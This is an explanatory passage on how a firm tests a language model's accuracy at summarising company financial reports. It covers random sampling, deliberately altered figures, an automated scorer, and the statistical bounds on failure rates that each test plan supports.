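The firm lists the companies whose reports its staff expect to summarise and draws 60 at random, taking one report from each. All the reports should date from well after the model's knowledge cutoff. A random draw may contain very few companies from a small group. If banks make up 5% of the list, the sample will contain about three, and three passes give a bound of 63% for banks. If results for banks matter to the firm, it needs to sample them separately.

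The firm randomly assigns one of five alterations to each report, so that each alteration applies to 12 reports. The examples below come from a third-quarter report in which revenue grew by 20% both for the quarter (from 100 to 120) and for the nine months (from 275 to 330).

| Alteration | Right quarterly figures | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| This quarter's revenue raised from 120 to 125 | Revenue 125, growth 25% | Recalling the figures or giving a fixed answer |
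| Last year's quarter lowered from 100 to 96 | Revenue 120, growth 25% | Recalling the growth rate |
| Nine-month revenue raised from 330 to 341 | Revenue 120, growth 20% | Taking growth from the nine-month columns, which would give 24% |
| The columns for the two years swapped, along with their headings | Revenue 120, growth 20% | Choosing a column by its position |
| All amounts converted from millions to thousands | The same amounts and percentages | Misreading the scale |

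In each case, the firm also corrects the costs, totals and comments that depend on the altered figure. It deletes any stated growth rate so the model has to calculate one.

The model summarises three versions of every report, each in a new conversation: the original, the altered report, and a copy with the stated growth rate deleted but no figures changed. The original shows how accurate the model is in normal use, and the copy shows whether the deletion alone causes errors. A report passes only if all three summaries are right, so the firm gets 180 summaries but only 60 independent tests.

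A program scores each summary by comparing the required figures with answers that the firm worked out beforehand. The firm tests the program on 20 summaries from different reports, each with a planted error, including figures with the right digits but the wrong quarter or unit. If the program catches all 20, it probably misses fewer than 14% of such errors. People should also read some of the summaries it passes, because it does not check the words around the figures.

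If all 60 reports pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%. For each single alteration, the bound after 12 passes is 22%, so the firm cannot claim a rate below 5% for any one of them. Requiring 60 passes out of 60 would also often reject good models, since a model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass only 55% of the time. A plan with 93 reports and one permitted failure supports the same 5% limit, and that model would pass it 76% of the time. The firm must choose a plan before it sees any results, because starting with 60 reports and adding 33 after a failure would give a bad model a second chance to pass.

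If the firm changes the prompt to correct a failure, it needs a new sample of reports, because the new prompt may suit the old ones particularly well. When the model changes, the firm can run a quick check on ten new reports. If the failure rate has jumped to 30%, there is a 97% chance that the model will fail on at least one of them. But ten passes only support a failure rate below 26%, so the firm should still repeat the full test before relying on the new version. If nothing changes for a year and the firm tests 60 different companies each quarter, 240 passes would support a failure rate below 1.2%.
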